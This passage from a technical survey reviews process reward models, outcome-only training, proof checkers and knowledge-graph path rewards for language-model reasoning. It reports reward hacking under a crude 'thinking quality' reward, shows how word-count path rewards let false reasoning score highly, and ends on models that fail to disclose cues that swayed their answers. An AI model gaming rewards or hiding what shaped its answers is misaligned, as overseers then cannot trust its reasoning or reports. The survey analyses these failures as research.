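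Yuan and colleagues see an advantage in having the score fall between the average final reward, which Math-Shepherd's soft labels estimate, and the maximum, which its hard labels estimate. Such a score might avoid the errors of both. At β = 0.05, though, the score is close to a hard label. It is 0.97 when final rewards of 1 and 0 are equally likely, and still 0.88 when the chance of a reward of 1 is only one in ten.

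### What the identity proves

The derivation does not use the training labels, so it holds for any two language models as long as the reference model gives some probability to everything the trained model might write. If someone trained a model to favour solutions with many commas, r(y) would measure commas, and the running sum would be an exact soft average of the comma reward still to come. The identity therefore guarantees that the step scores are consistent with the model's scores for whole responses, but not that either set of scores is right.

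If the whole-response scores were right for every solution the reference model could write, the running sum would track expected success rather than validity. The false step "20 − 14 = 8" in the pen problem would therefore get a positive score.

The running sum also isn't a probability of success, because it starts at zero on every question, whether the reference model usually solves that question or almost never does. Like scores from Bradley-Terry training, implicit rewards are hard to compare across questions.

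Limited training data creates a practical weakness. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that training constrains only the total reward for each response. If a three-step solution should total 0.6, the splits (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.9, −0.4, 0.1) fit its label equally well. Perfect scores on every possible response would rule out all splits but one, because the reward for each opening would have to be consistent with all its continuations. But a real dataset has only a few solutions per question, and they soon diverge, so the learned split may follow formatting or other surface features that happen to correlate with success.

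### How well implicit rewards pick answers and find errors

Yuan and colleagues tested the idea in 2024 on 33,000 mathematics questions. They had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model write eight solutions to each question, and labeled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer. They then trained the same model on these labels, separately with DPO, cross-entropy and two other losses. For each of 500 competition problems, the resulting implicit PRMs chose among 4, 16 or 64 answers from each of three policies, scoring each answer by its lowest step score.

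The DPO version averaged 50.4% over the nine combinations and the cross-entropy version 48.4%. Yuan and colleagues' rebuild of Math-Shepherd on the same data averaged 47.8% and took about 39 times as much computation to develop as the cross-entropy version. Training the DPO version further on step labels from rollouts did not improve it. Yuan and colleagues warn against concluding that step labels are useless in general, since theirs were noisy.

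Although DPO is a preference method, the "preferred" solution in each of these pairs was the one with the right answer. The experiment therefore provides evidence about outcome labels, but little about labels that record human preferences.

Two of the control experiments suggest that the identity explains only part of the result. The untrained Llama model, ranking steps by its own probabilities, already averaged 45.8%. The DPO version also chose answers just as well when the researchers left out the reference model at the scoring stage. Leaving it out is equivalent to using a reference that gives every token the same probability, so the soft average runs over random strings, and how often those finish a proof shouldn't help in choosing answers. Although the model was a good scorer after DPO training, its own accuracy on the same 500 problems fell from 45.2% to 25.8%.

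All of this evidence concerns choosing answers. Implicit PRMs did poorly when researchers later tested them on ProcessBench. Gao and colleagues got an F1 of 25.4 from an implicit PRM with 0.6 billion parameters, and 27.8 from a DPO version. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained one with 4 billion parameters on 197,000 solutions and got 41.5. The same model scored 63.8 without this training when they prompted it to check each step. So the model could already find many of the errors, but the ratio of probabilities did not reflect that ability.

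*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. It compares implicit reward models with standard explicit ones, which compute a score with an added layer. The two kinds can share the same data, loss and language model, and differ only in how they compute the reward. The implicit ones still generalised worse, especially to unfamiliar data, mainly because they relied more on superficial cues in individual tokens. The same explanation seems plausible for step scores, because an implicit reward depends on the probability of the exact words and a sound step can be worded in many ways.

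Part of the problem can be fixed without new labels. Gao and colleagues kept the log ratio but trained it at every point in the solution instead of only at the end. At each point, they averaged the ratio over the tokens so far, then pushed the average up if the final answer was right and down if it was wrong. This raised F1 from 25.4 to 39.1 with the same outcome labels, so the original training method had left some of the information in those labels unused. The new target is again eventual success, much as in AutoPSV. They state explicitly that labelling the first part of a solution with its final outcome does not assert that every step in that part is correct.

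### PRIME: implicit rewards in training

Cui and colleagues used implicit rewards to train a policy rather than to choose among its answers. Their method, PRIME, starts from three copies of one language model, which serve as the policy, the implicit PRM and the fixed reference. Each round of training has five stages:

1. The policy writes four answers to each of 256 questions, and a program marks them by matching the known answer or running test cases.
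2. The system drops questions that are too easy or too hard for the current policy.
3. The implicit PRM and the reference model together score every token of the remaining answers.
4. The PRM trains on the new outcome marks.
5. The policy trains on the sum of two signals, the token scores from each point onwards and the outcome mark. The system measures both against the average for the other answers to the same question.

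In the first round the PRM and the reference are identical, so every ratio is 1, every token scores zero, and the policy learns only from the outcome marks. The token scores become informative as the PRM learns. Updating the PRM takes little extra work because the policy's training already needs the same answers and marks, whereas a PRM trained on step labels would need new labels in every round.

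PRIME raised a 7-billion-parameter policy's average score on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks from 28.8% to 41.0% in 240 updates. The same training with outcome rewards alone reached 36.9%, which PRIME had nearly matched after 80 updates (36.8%). PRIME's advantage was 5 points on the 500 competition problems but zero on AIME 2024, a much smaller and harder exam. With longer training, PRIME's average rose to 43.9%.

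These figures show that the token scores helped the policy learn, but not that they identified the wrong steps. A reward at every token might speed up training even if it only roughly indicates which parts of an answer go with success. Fan and colleagues give some evidence on this point, reporting that EurusPRM-Stage1, an implicit PRM that the PRIME team trained on outcomes, scored an F1 of 34.5 on ProcessBench. Other researchers have used implicit rewards outside mathematics, for example in DPRM, which applies them to paths through a knowledge graph.

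### A theorem on how much data outcome labels cost

Poor results from one method don't show that outcome labels lack the necessary information. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) study this question mathematically in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* In their model, an attempt has H steps, and each step earns a hidden reward. The learner receives each step's reward under process supervision but only the total under outcome supervision. The learner has a fixed set of n past attempts and a set F of candidate step-reward functions that contains the true one. It uses least squares to pick the candidate whose totals best fit the observed totals.

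The theorem says that with probability at least 1 − δ, for any policy,

|predicted total reward − true total reward| ≤ constant × H^(3/2) × √( C × log(|F|/δ) / n )

Both totals are averages over the attempts that the policy would make, and |F| is the number of candidates. The important quantity is the coverage, C. For each situation and action, we compute how often the new policy reaches that situation and takes that action, divided by how often the past attempts did. C is the largest of these ratios, so it is small when the data include many examples of everything the new policy does.

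Before this result, the obvious analysis compared whole attempts instead of single actions. Suppose there are ten steps with two options each, the past attempts chose at random, and the situation at each step does not depend on earlier choices. A new policy that always makes the same series of choices takes each of its chosen actions twice as often as the past attempts did, so C is 2, but it produces the whole series 1,024 times as often. The theorem allows the learner to use 2 instead of 1,024.

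This is surprising because errors in the step rewards can cancel. A learned function might give the first half of an attempt too much and the second half too little, and still fit every total. The proof assumes that the future depends only on the present situation. When many past attempts pass through the same situation, what came before it is therefore independent of what comes after, so the second half can't always cancel variation in the first half's error. If the totals fit well, the error on each side must be nearly constant. A new policy that mostly visits situations that are common in past attempts can't accumulate a large error.

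The data needed for a given accuracy grows with C and with H³. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps. If so, any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms. Their result extends to preference labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model, but the error bound is multiplied by e^(2V), where V is the largest possible total reward. That factor is 7.4 for V = 1 and about 22,000 for V = 5.

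For language models, the coverage assumption takes away most of the benefit. When a model writes text, its situation is everything written so far. Two solutions that differ in their first line never reach the same situation again, so covering single actions amounts to covering whole solutions. In the ten-step example, C rises from 2 to 1,024. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this in their analysis of DPO and suggest robotics as a setting where the tighter bound helps. The bound might also help with walks through a knowledge graph if only the current entity mattered, but in a question about a husband's birthplace, the earlier links matter too.

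The theorem also bounds the error in a policy's total reward, not the error in each step's score. Learned rewards that are half a point too high on every first step and half a point too low on every second step satisfy the bound perfectly but would be useless for finding mistakes. If only the final answer counts, the true reward function can be zero until the last step, so "process supervision" in this sense needn't include judging whether a step such as "4 × 3 = 14" is valid.

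In a follow-up, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for learners that gather their own data, again under a coverage condition. They also show that the near-equivalence has limits. In a family of two-step problems whose rewards depend on d hidden parameters, the number of attempts a learner needs grows roughly as d² with feedback on each step, but exponentially in d with only the total reward.

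Jia and colleagues also prove that, when step rewards are estimated from rollouts, training on the change in the chance of success leads to the best policy, but training on the chance itself may not. Suppose that after move A, success is 60% likely whatever happens next. After move B, the model that does the rollouts succeeds only 10% of the time, although one available next move always works. Adding up the chances gives 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for A and 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 for B, so the policy learns to choose A. Adding up the changes counts each gain once and correctly favours B. Setlur and colleagues' progress measure uses changes, and so does the implicit process reward, which scores each step as the difference between two running sums.

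### TIPS: training a verifier on its final verdict

The strongest evidence that outcome labels can produce a step-level verifier comes from TIPS, a method Fan and colleagues published in September 2026. Its step labels are written by a language model rather than computed from probability ratios. The model reads a problem and a solution, writes out its reasoning, marks each step as valid or invalid, and then predicts whether the answer is correct. Its reward is 1 if that prediction is right and 0 otherwise, regardless of how it marked the steps.

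The model writes several critiques of each solution, and training scores each critique against the group's average. If six of eight critiques reach the right verdict, the average is 0.75, so each of the six gets 1 − 0.75 = +0.25 and each of the other two gets 0 − 0.75 = −0.75. Training applies that score to every token in the critique, including the reasoning and the step marks. This should make careful checking more common if critiques that find the real error reach the right verdict more often.

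Fan and colleagues trained two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on 3,200 solutions with outcome labels. One is a "thinking" model, which reasons at length before it answers. For comparison, they also trained the non-thinking model as an implicit PRM and, separately, with SCAN, a recent method that uses rollout labels.

| Judge | Labels used in training | First-error F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
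| Implicit PRM | 197,000 outcomes | 41.5 | 68.8% |
| SCAN | Rollout labels | 61.7 | 69.2% |
| Non-thinking model, prompted only | None | 63.8 | 71.6% |
| Non-thinking model after TIPS | 3,200 outcomes | 77.7 | 72.8% |
| Thinking model, prompted only | None | 60.3 | 72.8% |
| Thinking model after TIPS | 3,200 outcomes | 85.2 | 73.3% |

The thinking model scores 85.2, above the 78.3 of Zhang and colleagues' 72-billion-parameter PRM, which trained on step labels, and a little below o1-mini's 87.9. Most of the differences again disappear in best-of-8 selection, where the implicit PRM and SCAN are less than half a point apart despite a 20-point gap in F1.

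The written reasoning was essential. When the researchers had the non-thinking model give its labels without any reasoning, the same training raised F1 by only 0.7 points. They also checked whether TIPS had simply made the model better at mathematics. Training the model to solve problems improved its score on one of two recent competitions but left its F1 at 62.8, slightly below where it started. TIPS raised F1 by 13.9 points without improving the model's results on either competition.

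Fan and colleagues support the method with a lower bound on how much information the reasoning carries about the step labels. The bound equals the initial uncertainty about the outcome, minus a term for wrong verdicts, minus the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if the step labels were known. For example, if the outcome is initially a coin toss (1 bit), the verdict is wrong 10% of the time (0.47 bits), and knowing the step labels would leave 0.1 bits of uncertainty, the reasoning must carry at least 0.43 bits about the step labels.

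That guarantee is weak because the bound can never exceed 1 bit when the outcome is yes or no, while locating the first error among ten equally likely steps takes 3.3 bits. Reasoning could satisfy the bound by establishing only that an error exists, without locating it. The bound does help predict where TIPS should struggle, which is where a model can guess the outcome without checking or where the steps don't determine the outcome.

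The first of these failures appeared in an older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its outcome judgments improved quickly, but its F1 peaked early and then fell. Fan and colleagues think it had learned a shortcut for detecting that a solution was wrong without locating the error. A version trained on DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning improved steadily on both measures. TIPS therefore seems to strengthen a checking ability that the model already has. "Outcome labels only" describes this last stage of training, not the model's earlier training.

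Outcome labels still leave a gap in principle when a solution reaches the right answer despite a wrong step, because the verifier is rewarded for predicting "correct" whether or not it flags that step. The verifier's explanations are also less reliable than its step marks. Two annotators with doctoral-level training read the non-thinking model's critiques of 60 solutions and found that it had located the first error correctly in 47, but had explained the error wrongly in 9 of those.

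Outside mathematics, the gains were much smaller. Fan and colleagues trained three models on tasks in which an assistant searches the web or uses other tools, and measured how often each model found the first bad action. The averages rose by 2.5, 5.4 and 4.5 points. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, two models gained 0.8 points each and the third lost 3.2. Attempts at search and tool-use tasks may fail because the assistant never took a necessary action or gathered too little evidence, which may leave no clearly invalid step to find.

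## The case for checking steps against an external structure

Step labels and outcome labels are both used to train a judge, which then has to score steps unlike the ones it was trained on. A third group of researchers prefers to check steps against a fixed structure, such as a proof checker, a set of written rules or a knowledge graph. A program applies the same test to every step, so there is no learned scorer that has to generalise or that a policy could exploit. However, someone first has to put the reasoning into a form the program can read, and the program tests only what its rules cover.

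### Proof assistants and rule checkers

Proof assistants are the strictest checkers. Lean is a language for writing mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check every step. A user builds a proof from commands called tactics, and after each one Lean either shows which goals remain or reports an error. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day without anyone having to read every line and judge whether it looked plausible (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

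A checker like this can also provide rewards during training. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, a 2026 conference paper, turns Lean's response to each tactic into a reward and balances it against the result of the whole proof. In tests with two theorem-proving models, this beat training on the final result alone in most settings. But Lean checks only whether a tactic is valid, so it accepts one that rewrites the goal in an equivalent form even if the proof gets no closer to completion.

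Lean can check a proof only after someone has formalised the statement. To check Maya's change, a person or a model has to turn the story about pens into 20 − 4 × 3 = 8. If they write 20 − 3 × 3 = 11 by mistake, Lean will accept a proof of that, and Maya will still be owed £8. Less formal checkers need preparation too. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) first fine-tunes the policy on artificial examples of reasoning in a predictable format, so that a program can pick out each claim and compare it with the truth. (A PRM trained on labels from formal tools, as in FOVER, still has to generalise like any other.)

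Few subjects outside mathematics have exact rules for checking reasoning steps, but judging whether flaws in a clinical trial could have biased its results comes close. Guidelines for medical reviews set out a fixed series of questions about each type of bias, and a decision tree converts the answers into a low, moderate or high risk. *Beyond Outcome Verification* (Pronesti, Belz and Hou, 2026) uses this structure to score a language model as it reads a trial report and works through the questions. A program gives the model points at each step for choosing the right question and answering it correctly, plus points at the end for the right risk level.

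They trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way and compared it with the same model trained only on the final risk level. On one test set, the step checks raised macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each risk level, from 70.2 to 76.7. The gains on two other test sets were much smaller, from 58.0 to 58.5 and from 45.1 to 47.2.

These "verifiable" rewards still depend partly on a language model's judgement. The guidelines fix the questions and the decision tree, but not the right answers for a particular trial. Pronesti and colleagues had Llama 3.1 405B write those reference answers, and had people verify some of its work. The program's comparison is exact, but it relies on these model-written answers. When prompted to assess trials directly, the same Llama model scored only 45.5 on the first test set, which is a reason for caution about its step labels.

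They also prove that their training favours correct reasoning on average. However, they assume that correct chains of reasoning earn more reward on average than incorrect ones, and the conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption. If correct chains average 3 points and incorrect ones 1, the overall average is between the two, so training that compares each chain with the average will favour the correct ones. The harder question is whether the rules do give correct chains more points, which depends on the reference answers.

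In *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*, Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026) use simpler checks that apply to more kinds of tasks. In mathematics, their program extracts numerical equations and tests them. In programming, it reruns the tests the policy wrote, and in document search, it checks that quoted evidence appears in the source. A 4-billion-parameter policy trained with these checks answered 60.18% of HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 57.73% when trained on answers alone.

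One advantage of checking steps against an external structure is that it can provide a training signal when a policy's attempts at a question are all right or all wrong. Training that compares each attempt's score with the group's average gets no signal from the answers in these cases, but the attempts may still differ in how many checks they pass.

Xu and colleagues state that passing a check establishes only the property it tests. Their arithmetic check would catch "4 × 3 = 14" in the pen problem. But in the problem about Tyrion's masks, the model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by two, and the check would miss this error because the resulting equation, 6 × 2 = 12, is correct.

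### A knowledge graph as the source of rewards

A knowledge graph might extend this kind of checking to subjects that have plenty of recorded facts but no proof checker. Kansal and Jha (2026) tried this in medicine in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*. They call the graphs implicit reward models because a path through the graph can supply the score, so nobody needs to train a reward model. "Implicit" has a different meaning in "implicit process reward", which involves a ratio of probabilities.

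The graph draws on the Unified Medical Language System, a large collection of biomedical terms and the links between them. A program picks a path of a given length, and a language model turns it into a multiple-choice question with four options. Each question comes with a right answer, a reference path and a written explanation. The training set has 24,660 questions from paths of one to three hops. The test set has 3,675 questions from paths of two to five hops, including four- and five-hop paths, which are longer than any in training.

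In training, the model first learns to imitate the written explanations for about 19,660 questions. It then answers the other 5,000 questions itself and learns from the sum of two rewards.

The answer reward is 0.1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. For the path reward, a program collects the words in the names of the entities on the reference path, then looks for them in the model's reasoning. Coverage is the share of those words that it finds. The path reward is

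R_path = min(1.2 × coverage + 0.3 × [at least two matches], 1.5)

The bracket equals 1 if at least two of the words appear and 0 otherwise. A further factor lowers the path reward for repetitive text. Without that factor, the extreme cases come out as follows:

| Final answer | Path words in the reasoning | Answer reward | Path reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | All | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
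| Wrong | All | −1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Right | None | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Wrong | None | −1 | 0 | −1 |

A wrong answer that includes just over two-thirds of the words on the path gets a higher reward than a right answer that includes none. The training method makes this worse, because it samples only two answers per question and scales their rewards relative to each other. The answer with the higher reward gets a positive adjustment and the other gets an equal negative one, however small the gap. Training therefore makes a wrong answer more likely when it is full of path words and is paired with a right answer that has none. Such pairs may be rare, since a right answer will usually mention some of the path. When two answers include the same share of the path's words, the right one's reward is always 1.1 higher.

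### What the path reward counts

We can apply the formula to the question of where Marie Curie's husband was born. The entities on its two-hop reference path contain four different words: Marie, Curie, Pierre and Paris.

A model that only restates the question uses two of the four words, because the question mentions Marie Curie. Its path reward is 1.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.9, out of a maximum of 1.5. The shortcut through Marie Curie's place of work uses three of the words and earns 1.2. The sentence "Pierre Curie was Marie Curie's brother, and she was born in Paris" uses all four and earns 1.5, although both of its claims are false.

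The reward ignores relations, the order of the steps and whether one step leads to the next, so it doesn't test topology. A model could shuffle its sentences and keep the same score. It would also score lower for following a different but equally good path through the graph, because the program compares the text with one stored path and never looks up the model's claims. Kansal and Jha's pseudocode describes a much stronger test, in which the program extracts triples from the reasoning and verifies them, but their formula only counts words.

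The paper's sample answers show that a model can get the right answer without following the reference path. One five-hop question is about a 17-year-old cancer patient who needs help with nutrition, and the right option is about the risk of birth defects from anabolic steroids. The reference path includes brain neoplasms (tumours) and the drug hydroxycarbamide, but neither appears in the model's reasoning, which goes more or less directly from steroids to the danger in pregnancy. The model also describes the 17-year-old as "not yet of childbearing age", a plain error that neither reward would penalise. Although the program built this question from a five-hop path, answering it doesn't take five steps of reasoning.

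### How much the path reward adds

Fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model by imitation on all the training questions gave 75.95% accuracy on the test set. Using the last 5,000 questions for reward training instead raised this to 83.62%. The gain was 7.5 points on four-hop questions and 11.1 points on five-hop questions, although the model had trained on neither. The reward-trained model also beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, leading general models at the time, but those models had no training on questions from this graph.

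Kansal and Jha conclude that the path reward taught the model to combine facts into longer chains. They have some evidence against simple memorisation. Only 1.0% of test questions share a complete three-triple chain with a training question, and accuracy was 82.0% on questions that share no triples with the training questions.

It is less clear that the longer questions are harder. The model's best result, 89.33%, was on the five-hop questions. If each hop added a chance of error, we would expect its worst result there. Perhaps the model got better at composing facts, or perhaps a question built from a longer path contains more clues.

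The 14-billion-parameter comparison also can't separate the path reward from reward training in general, because it has no version trained on the answer reward alone. Kansal and Jha did run that comparison on an 8-billion-parameter model:

| Reward used after fine-tuning | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 70.86% |
| Path reward only | 79.29% |
| Plain answer reward only (1 if right, 0 if wrong) | 79.46% |
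| Penalised answer reward only (0.1 if right, −1 if wrong) | 79.54% |
| Path reward and plain answer reward | 68.03% |
| Path reward and penalised answer reward | 82.20% |
| All rewards together | 55.21% |

The best combination improved on fine-tuning by 11.3 points. The penalised answer reward alone achieved 8.7 of those, and the path reward added 2.7. The path reward's gain is useful if it is real, but about three-quarters of the improvement needed no information about the path.

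The strongest evidence for the path reward is its performance when used alone. It worked about as well as a reward that checks only the final answer, although it never checks that answer. One explanation is that mentioning the right medical concepts leads the model to the right option. Another is that the runs had something in common that helped regardless of the reward. For instance, the reward stage updates all the model's parameters, whereas the fine-tuning stage updates only a small added set. When Kansal and Jha restricted the reward stage to that small set, accuracy fell to 66.75%.

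The 68.03% is hard to explain, and it casts doubt on the 2.7-point gain. The penalised answer reward is the plain one multiplied by 1.1, minus 1. Training compares answers to the same question, so subtracting 1 from every reward changes nothing. Used alone, the two answer rewards should therefore be equivalent, and their results do nearly match. Combined with the path reward, the penalised version differs only in giving the answer 10% more weight, which seems unlikely to turn 68.03% into 82.20%. Either results vary a great deal from one run to the next, or the runs differed in some way that the paper doesn't describe, or the 68.03%, which also appears in the paper for a different experiment, is a misprint. The paper gives one result per reward and no repeated runs, so a difference of 2.7 points could easily be noise.

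Training with all the rewards together reduced accuracy below the untrained model's 64.98%. The additional rewards were for similarity to the written explanation and for "thinking quality". The thinking score is crude. Half of it comes from writing more than 20 characters, and the rest comes from using words such as "first" and "therefore" and numbered lists. Kansal and Jha report that this reward often led to reward hacking.

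The path reward did worse in experiments that skipped fine-tuning. There the "path" runs included the answer reward too, so the comparison shows what happens when one adds the path reward to it:

| Training questions | Answer reward only | Answer and path rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 69.36% | 67.51% |
| 10,000 | 67.56% | 64.24% |
| 24,660 | 70.18% | 68.41% |

Adding the path reward lowered accuracy every time, and none of these runs reached the 70.86% of fine-tuning alone. Kansal and Jha infer that a model has to learn the facts of a subject before it can learn from rewards how to combine them. The results fit this explanation, but it limits the claim that the graph can act as a reward model, since the benefit appeared only in a model already trained to imitate thousands of explanations written from the graph's paths.

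### Paying for the path only when the answer is right

Stephen and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience*, fix the most obvious flaw in the formula. In their version, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, and the path reward, worth at most 0.8, is paid only if the answer is right. There is also a penalty of up to 1 for excessive length. A right answer therefore never earns less than 0 and a wrong one never more than −1, so no amount of name-dropping can put a wrong answer ahead. (Their pseudocode omits this condition, though the text calls it crucial.)

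Their graph has a different origin from the medical one. They had a language model extract triples from a single neuroscience textbook and kept only those that two other language models both accepted, which removed 1,843 of the first 8,000. Another model proposed new links, which went through the same filter, and the finished graph has 19,755 triples. Language models largely built this external structure, so a mistake that both checking models miss becomes part of the standard that the policy has to meet.

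Fine-tuning on one-hop and two-hop questions raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on questions of three to five hops from 78.1% to 87.3%. Reward training on another 5,000 two-hop questions raised it to 89.5%. The gains from this second stage were 2.0 points at three hops, 1.6 at four and 3.2 at five. There were 1,000 questions of each length, so chance could produce a gap of a point or two at any one length. Stephen and Jha credit the path reward with teaching the model to chain facts, but they didn't train a version on the answer reward alone. The 8-billion-parameter results in medicine suggest that such a version would show much of the same gain.

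Even with the condition on the answer, the path reward counts concepts and does not check relations or order. Stephen and Jha list "relation misattribution" among their trained model's recurring errors. The model names the right entities but connects them wrongly, for example by saying that one inhibits another when it only modulates it. The researchers attribute this to overlapping categories in the graph. The reward may also be partly responsible, since it gives the same score for either relation.

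Their showcase example has the same problem as the medical one. They write that the model identifies a population of local interneurons (nerve cells with short connections), links them to the cerebellum and from there reaches movement control. Neither interneurons nor the cerebellum appears in the printed reasoning, which starts from the symptoms in the question, rules out three options and picks the fourth. That is a sensible way to answer a multiple-choice question, but it doesn't follow the knowledge-graph path.

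### Checking relations and retrieved evidence

A path reward can check relations as well as entities. In *Explore-on-Graph* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the policy receives part of a knowledge graph with each question and reasons over it in text. The path reward is the share of triples in the reference path whose subject, relation and object all appear in the reasoning.

This would not reward the Curie shortcut, because text that covers only where Marie Curie worked doesn't contain "spouse" or "place of birth". But the three parts of a triple can appear anywhere in the text, and the triples can appear in any order. "Marie Curie's place of birth was Paris, and her spouse was Pierre Curie" contains every part of both triples, so it earns full marks even though it gives the wrong birthplace for her.

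Some of the reference paths also depend on a learned judge, although the program that gives the reward is fixed. When a dataset has no reference paths, Yan and colleagues collect the paths that reach the answer, up to a maximum length, and keep only those that Gemini 2.5 Flash judges to fit the meaning of the question.

The path reward made a modest difference to accuracy. On ComplexWebQuestions, a set of questions that need several facts from the public graph Freebase, removing it lowered Hit@1 from 82.6% to 81.5% and answer F1 from 73.9 to 70.8. The answer reward mattered far more. It normally gives credit for both finding all the right answers and leaving out wrong ones, and replacing it with a cruder reward based on Hit@1 reduced accuracy to 62.7%. The path reward also shortened the average output from 2,067 to 1,528 tokens and raised the share of reference triples that the model found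 from 68.9% to 72.3%.

*PathRouter* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a policy that searches for its own evidence. The policy queries a graph built from documents, reads the passages returned, and may search again before answering. The researchers worry about two cases that an answer reward handles badly. The policy may find nothing useful but answer correctly from memory, or it may find the right evidence but draw the wrong conclusion.

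PathRouter therefore measures "evidence-path overlap" as well as correctness. The name suggests a comparison of paths, but the program compares words in the retrieved passages with words in the passages that the dataset marks as relevant. It then adjusts how strongly each attempt affects the policy:

| Answer | Evidence overlap | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|
| Right | High | 1.0 |
| Right | Low | 0.5 |
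| Wrong | High | 0.3 |
| Wrong | Low | 1.0 |

A correct answer reached by luck gets half the usual reinforcement, and a good search that ends in a wrong answer gets less than a third of the usual penalty. The policy also earns a direct reward for overlap. When overlap is low, a frozen copy of the model that can see the relevant passages guides the policy's reasoning and search queries word by word.

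One of the paper's examples shows what word overlap can miss. The question is who directed a romantic comedy starring the rapper Ludacris and an actor from the television series *7th Heaven*. The answer is Garry Marshall, who directed *New Year's Eve*. A policy trained without PathRouter reaches this answer through the false claim that Halle Berry was in *7th Heaven*. The PathRouter policy reaches it through Barret Swatek, who was in *7th Heaven*. Wang and colleagues call this a valid link, but nothing the policy retrieved shows that Swatek was in the film. Jessica Biel is the actor who was in both the film and the series. The PathRouter policy's attempt has an overlap score of 0.111, just above the threshold of 0.1 for "high", so PathRouter would class it as a right answer with good evidence.

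On average, though, the method helps. A 7-billion-parameter policy reached a mean answer F1 of 62.7 over six sets of questions, compared with 57.8 for Graph-R1, an earlier system that trains on answers. Removing the direct reward for overlap barely changed answer F1 on HotpotQA, from 70.1 to 69.5, but lowered the evidence score from 53.1 to 47.2. Some of that drop is expected, because the reward is for the same quantity that the evidence score measures. Giving every attempt the same weight lowered answer F1 further, to 66.8. Information about the evidence seems to have been more useful for deciding how much to learn from each attempt than as an extra reward.

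Wang and colleagues also tested whether the policy's skill carries over to new questions. They trained it on one of the six sets, tested it on another, and divided its score by that of a policy trained on the second set. This ratio averaged 95.7% over all pairs and never fell below 89%. Graph-R1 averaged 85.8%. Search-R1, which searches ordinary text, averaged 70.6%, but it used a model with 1.5 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, so the comparison is unfair to it.

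These ratios are impressive, but they come from the complete method, including the word-by-word guidance, and the researchers didn't repeat the transfer test with parts of the method removed. All six sets also ask similar short factual questions. The result shows that the policy's search behavior carries over to new questions, but it doesn't show that a verifier can still find errors when the subject changes.

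## Whether preference-trained reward models respond to the reasoning

A developer who already has a reward model trained on whole answers could use it to score single steps instead of paying for step labels. This works only if the score depends on the reasoning and not just on features that usually accompany good reasoning, such as a clear layout, a confident tone or a right answer.

### Removing the question

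Researchers can test this by changing what a reward model sees and recording how its score moves. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, did so with solutions to mathematics problems. They made six changes, one at a time:

- They removed the question.
- They replaced it with a different question.
- They replaced the numbers in the question with random ones.
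- They removed the first half of the solution's steps.
- They removed the second half.
- They removed every step and left only the final answer.

Removing the question generally changed the scores of a 1.5-billion-parameter process reward model less than the other edits did. Changing the numbers in the question had a larger effect than removing the question. The ranking of the solutions also stayed closest to the original when only the question was missing.

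Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models check whether a solution is consistent rather than whether it solves the problem. They also measured the effect on best-of-8 accuracy, averaged over four sets of problems:

| What the reward model saw | 7B PRM, strong policy | 8B ORM, weak policy |
|---|---|---|
| Question and full solution | 66.7% | 35.2% |
| No question | 65.8% | 32.2% |
| First half of the steps missing | 66.2% | 32.2% |
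| Second half of the steps missing | 64.3% | 32.6% |
| A different question | 64.4% | 24.0% |
| (No selection, one answer per question) | 64.4% | 24.8% |

These figures support a weaker conclusion. With the strong policy, selection added only 2.3 points, so no change to the input could have lowered the score much. With the weak policy, selection added 10.4 points, and removing either the question or the first half of the steps reduced that gain by 3.0 points.

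Replacing the question removed the whole gain, so the models do not ignore it. A likelier explanation is that solutions repeat most of what matters in the question. The faulty solution to the pen problem mentions the £20, the four pens and the price of 3, so a reader could reconstruct the problem from it. Deleting the question therefore removes little information, while replacing it introduces a contradiction with the solution. A perfect verifier would react in much the same way, because changing the numbers in a question usually makes the old solution wrong, and its score should then fall.

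The missing question would matter for a solution based on a misreading of it, such as one that prices five pens instead of four and then calculates correctly. The study doesn't analyze such cases separately. None of its six changes puts a false step into an otherwise intact solution either, so it doesn't show whether the models would detect one.

The experiment also provides little evidence about preference-trained models, because Xu and colleagues deliberately chose reward models trained on correctness (three PRMs and one ORM). Preference training may make the problem worse, because both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so a model can often learn to tell them apart without using the prompt much. This is a guess that the experiment doesn't test.

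### Responses that hide what influenced them

In *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) approached reward models differently, by first testing whether language models disclose what influenced their answers. They added a cue to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option D. When a model switched to the suggested option, which was usually wrong, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the cue's influence. DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason mainly from rewards for right answers, mentioned it 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's ordinary model.

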